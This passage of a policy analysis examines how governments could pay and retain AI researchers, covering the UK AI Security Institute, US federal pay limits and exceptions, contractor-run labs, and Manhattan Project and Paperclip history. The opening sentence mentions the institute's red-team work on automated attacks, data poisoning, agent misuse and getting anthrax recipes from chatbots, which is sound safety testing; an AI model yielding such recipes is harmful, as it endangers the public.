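The institute's red team has published work on automated attacks, data poisoning and the misuse of AI agents, but the institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Mint reports that staff also have to sign strict non-disclosure agreements. Some secrecy is unavoidable because their work includes finding ways to get anthrax recipes from chatbots. But researchers would probably give up less pay for the scientific freedom the institute offers than for the freedom they would have at a university.

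### Recruitment and departures

The institute does not appear to publish its turnover or the number of posts it has failed to fill. Its technical staff grew by about 70 people in two years, so it can recruit at these rates. But this is a net figure, so it does not show how many people left.

The New York Times calls recruiting a challenge. The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, listed no technical vacancies in late November 2026. The institute may have filled every post, or it may have been between hiring rounds while it decided how to spend its new money.

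Besides pay, residence rules limit whom the institute can hire. It can take technical staff of almost any nationality, but some roles need a security clearance that usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. An engineer who has spent the last five years at a San Francisco lab would usually be ineligible for these roles at any salary. In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco to help it hire more top researchers, but its 2026 adverts list posts only in London and other British cities.

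Most of what is public about departures concerns senior people. The best-known are these:

- Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create the institute, left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).
- Irving left in 2026, after about two years, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and start a nonprofit that will work on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend).
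- Leung gave up her full-time roles at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. She took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).
- Antony Declercq, who was head of institutional strategy, now researches AI policy at RAND Europe, a research institute, as his profile there, RAND's *Antony Declercq*, shows.

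The institute has also changed directors at least twice. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, had replaced Oliver Ilott. By November 2026 it had two directors, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

None of the three people whose next jobs are known went to a frontier lab, whereas all nine founders who had left Thinking Machines by April 2026 did. This fits the idea that the institute attracts people who care less about money or about building the most capable models. But Declercq worked on policy, and three people are weak evidence about a technical staff of over 100. News coverage would also miss an engineer in their twenties who left for Anthropic after a year.

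Irving said he wanted to live in California, closer to his family, and no salary within the institute's bands would have solved that. Both he and Leung kept a connection with the institute, Irving as an adviser and Leung as vice-chair. Part-time roles like these are a cheap way to keep someone's advice. As oversight, they have the same weakness as the science centres' projects, because the institute does not know what an adviser does for the rest of the week.

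Parliament has paid more attention to access and staffing than to salaries. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team and urged the next government to let it recruit the people it needed, according to Research Professional News. It worried most that the institute could not see developers' future models. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, later questioned ministers about conflicts of interest when the chair of ARIA, another public research body, took a senior job at Anthropic. No committee or public auditor appears to have examined whether the institute pays enough.

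### Volunteers are the cheapest people to hire

Everyone at the institute applied to work there and thought its mission was worth the pay cut. A programme that had to keep most of the field's researchers could not count on those outside the institute to feel the same way.

Keeping all top researchers can cost far more than hiring the few who are most willing to take a pay cut. Suppose 500 researchers could each earn £2.3 million a year. To work for the government, 25 of them would accept a pay cut of up to £2.2 million a year, and the other 475 would accept a cut of up to £200,000. An institute with 25 posts could fill them at £145,000 each, or £3.6 million a year in total, and might conclude that mission can replace almost all of a researcher's pay. Keeping all 500 on a single pay scale would take £2.1 million each, or £1.05 billion a year.

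Nobody knows what share of researchers would accept the institute's salaries, because nobody has counted those who saw the salaries and never applied. The institute has hired about 100 people, so at least that many were willing. Many of them test models and have never led the training of one, so not all of them belong to the small group of model builders who command the highest pay.

Volunteers may also be the people a government least needs to keep away from dangerous work. Mint reports that staff at the institute privately worry about the safety of new AI systems, and that many want governments to intervene more. Even without the institute, researchers with these views would be less likely than most to join a secret project to build superintelligence. The Western grants to Russian scientists raised the same problem.

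The institute's work limits the comparison further. It tests models that companies have built and pays outside researchers to study safety. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects of its Alignment Project, a £27 million fund it runs with other organisations. This resembles redirection, except that no one has banned the work its staff used to do. They can return to a frontier lab whenever they like, and knowing that may make it easier to accept £145,000 for a while. A treaty that banned frontier work would remove that option, but it would also lower what other employers could offer. The institute's experience doesn't show which effect would be larger.

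## Federal pay limits in the United States and the legal exceptions to them

The UK institute tops up civil service salaries with an allowance. American agencies have less freedom to do this because Congress ties most federal employees' pay to that of political appointees. Legal exceptions allow higher pay, but most cover few posts or depend on an official's willingness to approve a very high salary.

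### The ordinary ceiling

Most office staff in the federal government are paid on a scale called the General Schedule. In 2025 its top salary was $195,200, the same as an assistant secretary's. Cabinet secretaries earned $250,600, the top rate on a separate scale, the Executive Schedule. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues in its brief *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that these limits keep AI experts out of government.

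Bonuses can raise pay only so far, because salary and bonuses together can't exceed $250,600. An agency can add up to 25% of salary on its own, or up to 50% if the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, agrees. Someone on $195,200 who gets a 25% bonus makes $244,000. A 50% bonus would bring the total to $292,800, but the ceiling cuts it to $250,600, so OPM's approval adds only $6,600 for the people an agency most wants to keep.

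In its proposal *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation in Washington, says new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the pay limit for ordinary government staff, and senior researchers five times the limit or more. If it means the $195,200 limit, that is about $390,000 for new PhDs and $976,000 or more for senior researchers. A research scientist at OpenAI with an average share award made roughly $2 million in 2025.

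### The Commerce Department's centre

The closest American equivalent to the UK institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre's official page now uses the name *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre still does much the same work, testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, comparing American models with foreign ones and helping companies write voluntary standards.

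The centre offered an AI research scientist in Washington or San Francisco $120,579 to $195,200 in December 2025, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. Although NIST has its own pay system, which links raises to performance, the top of the range was the General Schedule limit. The UK institute's top rate is almost the same.

The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts this at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. The centre's careers page on the NIST website does not give the number of staff, but $10 million would pay the salaries of at most 51 people at the top rate, with nothing left for benefits, offices or computing.

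Congress may give the centre more money. A bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte would provide $20 million a year, and Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told him in July 2026 that the centre could use more money to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". A larger budget would let the centre hire more people and buy more computing power, but it would not raise the legal limit on what the centre can pay a researcher.

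The centre does not seem to be recruiting for now. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams and says none is hiring. Unlike the UK institute, the centre employs only its own country's citizens, which rules out many researchers at American labs whatever the salary.

The centre's recent troubles have probably also lowered M, the non-pay value of working there. It has had no permanent director since the summer, and staff have left. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the order may have come later or allowed exceptions. But ABC News reports that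 the centre had stopped publishing its research by November.

If AI researchers would accept 25% less pay in return for the right to publish, as Stern found among biologists, a researcher who would accept $195,200 with publishing rights would need about $260,000 without them. That is more than the $250,600 ceiling on pay and bonuses, so the centre could not make up for the loss of those rights under the ordinary rules.

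Some staff may get more influence in return. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* repeats a report from October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Being close to the president would attract some researchers, much as access to ministers does in Britain. Others would worry that politicians might change or suppress their findings.

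The "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, is a committee that coordinates federal agencies, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary. It does not offer researchers another employer, because it will not function as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, a profile of the intelligence chief who leads it. The White House has released few details, and no published account mentions special pay powers. But one of its vice chairs is Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and OPM must approve use of the main exception to the pay ceiling.

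### Exceptions for federal employees

One exception to the federal pay limits is critical position pay, under section 5377 of title 5 of the US Code. An agency can ask the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) for permission to pay more for a post that needs an extremely high level of expertise and is critical to an important mission. OPM consults the White House budget office before it decides. The salary can be as high as a cabinet secretary's, or higher if the president approves it in writing, in which case the law sets no maximum. At most 800 posts across the government can have critical position pay at any time.

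The centre could pay a researcher $2 million a year without a new law from Congress, but the president would have to approve the salary. The centre's entire $10 million budget would cover only five such salaries. The president would also have to justify paying a model tester five times the president's own salary of $400,000. A salary a few hundred thousand dollars above the ceiling seems much more likely.

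The first of the Pentagon's two further exceptions lets it hire "highly qualified experts" for up to five years, with a possible sixth, and make payments on top of their salaries. Section 9903 of title 5 allows up to 2,500 of these experts and caps their total yearly pay at the vice president's official salary, which was $289,400 in 2025.

The second exception applies to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Section 4092 of title 10 lets its director designate five posts with salaries of up to 150% of a cabinet secretary's. In 2025 that limit was $375,900, slightly less than the Federation of American Scientists' figure for a new PhD's pay at an AI company.

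| Authority | Highest yearly pay (2025 rates) | Number of posts | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary salary plus bonuses | $250,600 | no fixed number | the agency, and OPM for bonuses above 25% |
| Critical position pay | $250,600, or no fixed limit with the president's approval | 800 across the government | OPM, after consulting the budget office |
| Pentagon's highly qualified experts | $289,400 | 2,500 | the defence secretary |
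| DARPA's special posts | $375,900 | 5 | DARPA's director |

NIST can't use either of the Pentagon's exceptions. The America First Policy Institute proposes that Congress extend the first to other agencies, letting each hire up to 20 AI experts on similar terms. If the $289,400 limit stayed, the experts could earn $38,800 more than the ordinary ceiling allows. That might persuade someone choosing between the government and a university, but it would hardly matter to someone with a $2 million offer.

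NIST can already avoid much of the paperwork that slows federal hiring. *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, a 2026 NIST job advert, says the centre can hire directly because NIST has a severe shortage of candidates. The appointment can be extended for up to four years. New staff may have to serve a trial year, after which they lose the job unless an official certifies that keeping them is in the public interest. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job therefore risks being out of work a year later, which raises the salary the centre would have to pay.

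### Laboratories run by contractors

The government can avoid its own pay scales by hiring a contractor to run a laboratory, because the scientists then work for the contractor. The University of California ran Los Alamos this way during the Manhattan Project, and contractors still run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA.

The federal government limits how much it will reimburse contractors for each employee's pay. Under section 4304 of title 41 and a similar law for the Pentagon, Congress set the limit at $487,000 per employee in 2013. The limit rises each year with wages and had passed $600,000 by 2023. It covers salary, bonuses, deferred pay and some pension contributions. A contractor can pay more but has to cover the difference itself. With a $600,000 limit, that would be $400,000 a year for a laboratory scientist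 paid $1 million. Few universities or nonprofits could cover that much for many people.

The same laws let the head of an agency make "narrowly targeted exceptions" for scientists, engineers and other specialists if the agency would otherwise lose access to skills it needs. They do not cap the salary or fix the number of posts. On paper, the commerce secretary could agree to reimburse a laboratory for a $2 million salary without the president's signature.

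This is probably the best route to high pay for a small number of researchers. The pay would still have to be reasonable, and auditors and members of Congress would ask the agency to justify it. The agency could easily describe an exception for 20 people with rare experience as narrowly targeted, but an exception for the whole research staff of a national project would be harder to defend and might require Congress to write a new rule.

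### Shares in AI companies

A researcher who accepts federal pay may also have to sell shares. Section 208 of the federal criminal code (title 18) forbids government employees to work on matters that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests. Someone who owned OpenAI shares could not test OpenAI's models for the Commerce Department's centre. Government lawyers might also stop that person from testing Anthropic's models, because a serious flaw in one of them could benefit OpenAI.

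Employees can sometimes keep their shares if they stay out of matters that could affect the shares' value, but a model tester who can't work on the leading AI companies has little left to do. The official who appoints an employee can also grant a waiver if the investment is too small to affect the person's judgement, which would be difficult to argue for someone with $10 million in one company. An automatic exemption covers up to $15,000 of shares in an affected company, but only if the shares trade on a stock exchange.

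The remaining option is to sell the shares. Suppose a researcher owns $10 million of shares in a private AI company and expects them to grow by 30% a year, to $16.9 million after two years. If the researcher sells them to take a government job and earns 5% a year on the proceeds, the money grows to about $11 million over the same period. The expected loss is $5.9 million, or more than $2.9 million for each year of service, which is about 15 times the centre's top salary. A researcher who expects the shares to fall would expect no loss from selling and might already want to sell.

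If the company is still private, the researcher may also have to wait for a chance to sell. A stock market listing would remove the wait, but then everyone could see how much the researcher was giving up whenever the price rose.

Congress lets federal employees who have to sell shares because of a conflict of interest postpone the capital gains tax. They must get a certificate and put the money into government bonds or diversified funds. If the whole $10 million were profit, this would postpone a tax bill of at least $2 million. But the researcher would still lose any future growth in the shares.

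Even a researcher who has sold everything can face objections over a former employer. In April 2026 the centre's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within days, after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report repeated in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, resigned three months later. Most people who know how companies train frontier models learned it at one of a few companies. If the White House objects to one of those companies, the centre loses many of its best candidates.

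Another criminal law, section 209 of title 18, generally bars outside employers from topping up a government employee's salary for government work. OpenAI could not lend the centre a researcher on a government salary of $195,200 and pay the other $1.8 million itself, unless one of the exceptions for temporary and part-time staff applied.

### Temporary and part-time service

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can borrow an employee from a university, nonprofit or contractor-run laboratory and share the cost instead of paying the full salary. A nonprofit could pay a researcher $500,000 and lend them to the centre, which might cover $195,000 of that salary. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits among the ways to get involved. The act does not cover ordinary companies, where most of the best-paid researchers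 work.

The Pentagon has an exchange programme that lets company employees work there temporarily while their company keeps paying them. Researchers on loan probably keep earning shares too, so they lose little or no pay. Conflict-of-interest rules still apply, so a researcher on loan from Google could work on the Pentagon's own software but not on a decision about buying Google's. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to extend the programme to other agencies.

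Part-time staff can also keep their company pay. A *special government employee* can work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping a private job, as Elon Musk did in 2025. The rule against outside salaries does not apply to these employees, but section 208 does, and it treats an employer's financial interests as the employee's own. A researcher still employed by OpenAI therefore could not test its models for the government, even after selling all their shares.

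The same year, the US Army made four people from the technology industry, including Andrew Bosworth of Meta, lieutenant colonels in its Reserve. They were reportedly expected to serve about 120 hours a year, or three working weeks. Bosworth could keep his job at Meta, so the Army got some of his time for very little money. The appointments suggest that some rich executives value the status of public service, but we can't tell from them whether the executives would serve full time.

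The America First Policy Institute wants a larger reserve of technologists who serve as special government employees, and suggests that Congress give the Pentagon $100 million to try it. Such a reserve could provide good advice on buying and using AI, but it would be a poor way to oversee AI researchers, because they would still spend about half the working year or more at a company.

Full-time tours are a little better for this purpose. In December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, which is meant to bring about 1,000 people into federal agencies for one or two years. It received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month. A think tank estimates that $50 million would cover a third of the fellows' salaries, which implies an average salary of about $150,000.

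The fellowships drew 35,000 applicants, 35 for every place, but it is unknown how many of them could have got a job at a frontier lab. Applying takes little effort, and the fellowships cover many kinds of technical work, so the number of applicants does not prove that the government can recruit top AI researchers at these salaries.

### Would a national AI laboratory close the gap?

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to set up a National AI Laboratory run by a contractor. It would be a federally funded research and development center, like the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Its staff would study how to measure AI models, look for security weaknesses, help write international standards and advise on export controls.

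The smaller version of the proposal would employ dozens of researchers and support staff for a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the proposal cites the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh, which has about 700 staff and a yearly budget of about $130 million.

The proposal says such a laboratory could recruit from the same people as industry, but it does not say what it would pay them. Suppose it paid its best researchers $600,000, which is close to the limit on what the government reimburses without a special exception. The staying condition then gives the value each researcher would have to place on the post itself, assuming no obstacles to taking the outside offer:

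| Outside offer (P) | M needed at the $195,200 ceiling | M needed at a laboratory paying $600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $390,000 (new PhD) | $195,000 | none |
| $976,000 (senior researcher) | $781,000 | $376,000 |
| $2 million (average OpenAI research scientist) | $1.8 million | $1.4 million |
| $30 million (top of the market) | $29.8 million | $29.4 million |

The laboratory could match industry pay for new PhDs with less than $600,000. It comes close for senior researchers at the lower end of the federation's estimate. If they would take 25% less for the freedom to publish, as Stern's biologists did, they would accept about $732,000, and the laboratory would need a special exception for only the last $132,000. An OpenAI research scientist would still have to take a 70% pay cut. For the highest-paid researchers, the laboratory's pay is hardly more competitive than the civil service's.

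The full version would also need a larger budget than the proposal's comparison suggests. The Software Engineering Institute spends about $186,000 per employee on everything, including offices and equipment, which is less than the top salary at the Commerce Department's centre. If 100 of the laboratory's 700 staff earned $600,000 each, their salaries would use $60 million of the $130 million. The remaining $70 million would leave about $117,000 for each of the other 600 employees, and it would also have to pay for computing.

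The smaller version of the laboratory could more easily afford high salaries. With a budget of $30 million, it could pay 30 researchers $600,000 each and have $12 million left for support staff and computing. It could spend much less on computing than a company does because it would not train leading models from scratch, which the federation says can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

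The laboratory would lose some recruits by leaving out frontier training, but the freedom to choose and publish their research might attract others. The federation argues that many leading industry researchers have been looking for university jobs, despite the much lower pay, because companies restrict what they can study and publish. It gives no figures, and Akcigit and colleagues found that a growing share of university researchers were leaving for industry up to the early 2020s.

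Researchers' promised freedom would also depend on the Commerce Department. The federation cites experts who think the best sponsors set the goals and let a laboratory decide how to reach them. It also acknowledges complaints that the Energy Department's closer supervision of its laboratories has led to micromanagement. After what happened at the Commerce Department's existing centre, a researcher might want the laboratory's contract to guarantee the right to publish.

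The laboratory would have an advantage over the civil service on shares, because its researchers would work for the contractor and section 208 would not normally apply to them. But federal rules require these laboratories to be objective and free from conflicts of interest, so the contractor could hardly let someone with $10 million in OpenAI shares grade OpenAI's models. It might instead assign that person to basic research or models from other countries, or let them sell the shares gradually.

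Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up after the government announced them. The Commerce Department, for example, announced its cybersecurity centre in April 2013 and chose a contractor in September 2014. AI pay can change a lot in that time, so a salary that looks competitive when Congress approves the budget may not be competitive when the laboratory opens.

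## Pay and motive in the Manhattan Project and Operation Paperclip

The US government set up Los Alamos, its best-known contractor-run laboratory, in a few months. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, reached New Mexico with a few staff on 15 March 1943, and by the end of April scientists were meeting at the laboratory to plan an atomic bomb. Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that some proposals for a government AI programme are modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb.

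Los Alamos matched many of its scientists' previous pay, and a large part of the technical staff left soon after the war. The Manhattan Project is therefore weak evidence that scientists will accept low pay when their country needs them.

### No loss, no gain

The laboratory had two ways of setting scientists' salaries. Many younger scientists were on a scale drawn up by the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that funded military research. Their pay depended on their degrees and how long ago they had earned them. Others kept their previous salaries, a principle known as "no loss, no gain". University salaries usually covered ten months of work, so academics received 12/10 of their old salary for a full year.

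A professor who had earned $4,000 would therefore have received $4,800 a year, or $400 a month. That is nearly $90,000 a year in 2025 prices. Above $400 a month, salaries were practically frozen.

Under this principle, S (the sanctioned pay) was about the same as the scientist's previous pay. The mission had to make up for isolation and secrecy, but not for a lower salary. Los Alamos is therefore weak evidence that scientists will take a large pay cut for their country.

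Applying "no loss, no gain" to AI researchers would be very expensive. Matching Matt Deitke's pay at Meta would cost an average of $62.5 million a year, which is close to the entire wartime civilian payroll at Los Alamos in today's money. In June 1945, the laboratory paid about $175,000 to salaried staff and $130,000 to hourly workers. At that rate, the annual payroll was $3.7 million, or about $65 million in 2025 prices, excluding the many soldiers on Army pay.

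Technicians without degrees often earned more than young scientists, because the laboratory had to pay them the going rate. They were also harder to recruit. Scientists put up with the isolation largely because they found the work interesting and knew how important it was. Only employees with scientific training could attend the weekly colloquium, which gave them a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's progress. An institution that hides its purpose from some of its staff can't expect them to accept any less pay for the sake of the mission.

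Salaries were still the laboratory's biggest personnel problem. Recruits from industry earned more than academics because their previous salaries had been higher. The younger scientists' pay scale provided for annual raises, but the Army officer in charge of the contract refused to approve any until the laboratory had an official salary policy. The laboratory proposed one in June 1943 and got approval in February 1944. Basing pay on previous earnings can be cheaper than a single scale, but people resent earning less than a colleague who does the same work.

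### Why scientists came and stayed

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and several other senior scientists had left Europe because of fascism. In June 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt wrote to the staff that American science would be equal to whatever the enemy was planning.

Fear of a German bomb can't explain why the scientists stayed to the end. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb. Almost all of his colleagues kept working, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States was still fighting Japan, and the scientists were close to finishing the bomb they had worked on for two years.

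It is hard to tell how much patriotism kept scientists on the Manhattan Project, because few had a better offer. Most American physicists were already doing war work, and federal wage controls limited what employers could pay. Someone who left Los Alamos would probably have gone to another war laboratory for a similar salary.

Young men also faced the draft. The average age of the scientific and technical staff was under 30, and the laboratory worked hard to get them deferments. In February 1944 the War Department stopped allowing deferments for its own and its contractors' employees under 22. The Army drafted the laboratory's youngest scientists and then sent them back to the same work in uniform, as members of its Special Engineer Detachment. They earned a soldier's pay and could not resign, so the barrier (r) in the staying condition was almost 100% for them.

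Civilians could leave, and some did. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse who helped run the laboratory, left in May 1943 after objecting to the security rules.

The scientists had strongly opposed the military practice of telling people only what they needed for their own task. The project's leaders agreed to let them talk freely inside the laboratory but isolated it from the outside world. Until the autumn of 1944, staff could not travel beyond the local area or meet outside acquaintances except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. From December 1943, military censors read their mail.

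The arrangement probably made the posts more attractive to scientists than strict secrecy between teams would have. Scientists could still work on hard problems with some of the best physicists in the world, which many of them valued most about the job. Whole research groups had moved to Los Alamos from universities such as Princeton, Stanford and Minnesota. An AI laboratory with secrets to protect could offer researchers the same terms.

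Free discussion also made spying easier. The project retained the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, who did his job and stayed until 1946. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, drawing on the Soviet spying, expects important ideas to leak from an AI project even if its security is as good as it was at Los Alamos.

### Departures after August 1945

When Japan surrendered in August 1945, the scientists at Los Alamos lost their main reason for being there. *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official account of the laboratory's next 17 months, says that technical work practically stopped. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* describes a "mass exodus" that began before the end of the summer.

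Oppenheimer resigned from Los Alamos in October 1945. According to Truslow and Smith, eight people had led the laboratory's technical divisions before the end of the war, including Bethe and Enrico Fermi. All eight had left by 8 February 1946, less than six months after the surrender. Almost all of their successors had long experience at Los Alamos, so the laboratory still had people who knew how to do the work.

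The laboratory also had to replace about 1,600 enlisted men as the Army discharged them. Most had worked hard during the war but afterward lost all interest in the laboratory. Many had been at university when the Army drafted them and were eager to finish their degrees, according to *Nuclear testing continues*, a history from the Y-12 uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

Some of the reduction was deliberate. Norris Bradbury, who replaced Oppenheimer, expected the staff to shrink to about a third of its wartime size. The soldiers had lived in barracks, but the civilians who replaced them would bring families, and there weren't enough houses. Still, Bradbury was losing people he wanted to keep. Y-12 mentions several letters he wrote in 1946 to share his worries with General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project.

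Universities, which now lose AI researchers to industry, were among the strongest bidders for Los Alamos staff in 1945. The bomb had made physicists famous, and universities trying to rebuild their science departments offered them large salaries, as did some companies.

Those who remained disagreed about what the laboratory was for. Truslow and Smith report that one group, led by a very senior scientist, wanted to close it and leave it as a monument, another wanted it to do only peaceful research, and a third thought it had to keep designing and making weapons. A scientist who had been proud to work on the bomb during the war might not have wanted to build more of them in peacetime.

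The departures don't measure how much people had valued the wartime mission, because outside offers improved at the same time. Suppose a physicist earned $4,000 a year at Los Alamos in 1944 and could have earned the same at another war laboratory. Suppose also that the mission and colleagues, after subtracting for the isolation, were worth $500 a year to the physicist. Los Alamos could have kept the physicist for $3,500. After the war, a university offers $5,500, and the physicist now values the post at minus $500, so Los Alamos has to pay $6,000. Of the $2,500 increase, $1,500 comes from the better offer and $1,000 from the loss of the mission.

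### How the laboratory kept a peacetime staff

The laboratory introduced a new salary scale in February 1946 to attract people who had earned more elsewhere. In October 1945 Bradbury had told the staff that another bomb test "might even be FUN", according to OSTI's *Los Alamos After the War*, a US Energy Department history. But the military's plan to test atomic bombs on ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific was unpopular with scientists. Truslow and Smith report that the laboratory offered a premium wage to recruit staff for the tests, partly because the work would be overseas. The tests took up about an eighth of the staff's time.

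Living conditions also drove people away. In February 1946 the water pipes froze for several weeks, and residents collected water in buckets from tank trucks. OSTI reports that Groves responded by improving housing, utilities and community facilities. Reliable housing might have mattered as much as a raise to a scientist with a family.

Groves also moved routine work elsewhere so that Los Alamos could concentrate on developing weapons. Weapons assembly went to a base in Albuquerque, and the chemical company Monsanto took over some manufacturing at its Ohio plant. Bradbury offered scientists more research of their own, including work on peaceful uses of nuclear energy and on whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. The laboratory bought the particle accelerators it had borrowed during the war, except one, which it could not buy and decided to replace with a larger machine.

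The laboratory ran university-style courses for younger staff during working hours. Nearly 700 people enrolled, and 134 earned college credit. Truslow and Smith thought the courses interfered with the laboratory's work. The courses were also meant to help people return to university, so they may have encouraged some to leave. Bradbury later invited western universities to let their graduate students do thesis research at Los Alamos, which gave young scientists a way to work there without giving up a doctorate.

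Some senior scientists who would not stay full time agreed to come back as consultants. In August 1946, 57 people from outside the laboratory, including consultants, attended a six-day conference there. The consultants were useful but hard to oversee, like the UK AI Security Institute's part-time advisers.

One of the most effective changes cost the laboratory nothing. It had always paid for departing staff to travel home, but in May 1946 it announced that, with a few exceptions, it would stop doing so on 1 September. Undecided employees had to make up their minds because leaving would soon become more expensive. Some left and the others committed to stay, as the laboratory had expected. Bradbury could accept these departures because he wanted a smaller, more committed staff. The same deadline would be risky for a programme that needs to keep particular people out of other laboratories, since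 it would give them a reason to leave early.

The Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, took over on 1 January 1947. The University of California continued to run the laboratory, and civilians replaced the soldiers who had handled security and administration. According to OSTI, the security gates came down in 1957 and Los Alamos became an open town. Bradbury remained director until 1970, and the laboratory's scientists played a critical part in developing the hydrogen bomb. The government kept a weapons laboratory going in peacetime, but with different leaders and much better living conditions.

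### German engineers under Paperclip

As Germany collapsed in 1945, several countries competed for its weapons scientists. The American programme, Project Overcast, began that July. Its rules covered how to seize, hold, use and return enemy specialists, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip*. The programme became known as Paperclip in March 1946, after protests over giving military work to former enemies. It was meant to put German scientists to work on American research and keep them away from the Soviet Union.

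About 1,500 German and Austrian scientists and technicians came to the United States between 1945 and 1962, according to Library of Social Science's *Wernher von Braun's "Rocket Team" and America's Military-Industrial Complex*. The best known was Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the V-2 rocket.

The history only partly supports the claim by Scher and colleagues that Overcast controlled researchers "by simply paying them well". It shows that a state can recruit and keep a rival's scientists, but high pay played little part at first.

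Von Braun's group sought out the Americans before anyone had offered them a salary. Library of Social Science recounts that they hid in Bavaria and waited for American troops because they feared the SS would kill them to prevent their capture by the Allies. In May 1945, von Braun's brother Magnus rode a bicycle up to an American sentry and told him that the inventor of the V-2 wanted to surrender. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Our German Scientists* (2016), the sentry thought Magnus was mad.

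The Army put von Braun's team on short contracts and sent them to Fort Bliss, Texas. It gave each man an allowance of about $6 a day and paid his salary in marks to his family in Germany. At first the men could not leave the base without an escort. They had entered the country without ordinary immigration visas, so their right to remain depended on the Army. Several years later, many crossed into Mexico and came back through official channels to become legal immigrants.

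In time, the government could also offer scientists a permanent life in America. Physics Today's *Physicists as reparations* includes a photograph of European scientists swearing allegiance to the United States in 1952 at Fort Monmouth, an Army research centre in New Jersey. But the government could also send people back. The National Archives' *Interagency Working Group (IWG)* page describes Georg Rickhey, a former official at the underground factory that made V-2s. He arrived in 1946 and left the next year, when an American military tribunal tried and acquitted him of war crimes.

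The engineers had few good alternatives in Germany. Its cities were in ruins, food was scarce and the mark bought very little. The Allies had also banned military research there, so rocket engineers could not legally continue their work at home. Soviet weapons scientists later had poor alternatives for much the same reasons, but the Germans at Fort Bliss also had little freedom to leave. Modest pay, support for their families and the chance to keep building rockets were enough to keep them.

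Pay mattered more once scientists had better options. An American recruiter first contacted Hans Dolezalek, a German meteorologist, in 1953, but he did not visit the United States until 1958, for a conference. He then took a job under Paperclip at AVCO, a defence company in Massachusetts, for $13,000 a year (about $145,000 in 2025 prices), twice what Fort Monmouth had offered him. By then West Germany's economy had recovered, and American companies were competing with the Army for some of the same people.

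Some recruits still had poor options. One man who joined the programme in 1959 had been washing dishes in Canada when he asked von Braun for a job. Dolezalek's position was closer to that of an AI researcher with several good offers, and the private company in his case paid twice as much as the government laboratory.

### A common enemy, the draft and private employers

The Manhattan Project could draw on a fear of Germany shared by scientists from many countries. Refugees from Europe and members of the British team had as much reason as Americans to want Germany defeated. AI companies also employ people from all over the world, including China, so a national project to stay ahead of China would motivate some of them and repel others. Under a treaty between the United States and China, there would be no common enemy, so the motive would have to be fear of AI itself. Some researchers feel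 that fear strongly, but Hatz lists disagreement about the risks as one of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons.

The United States has not drafted anyone since 1973. Even if Congress brought the draft back, the experience of the soldiers at Los Alamos suggests that it would be a poor way to keep scientists for decades. They worked well during the war, but most wanted only to go home once it ended. A treaty that restricts AI research might have to last for decades, with no victory to end it.

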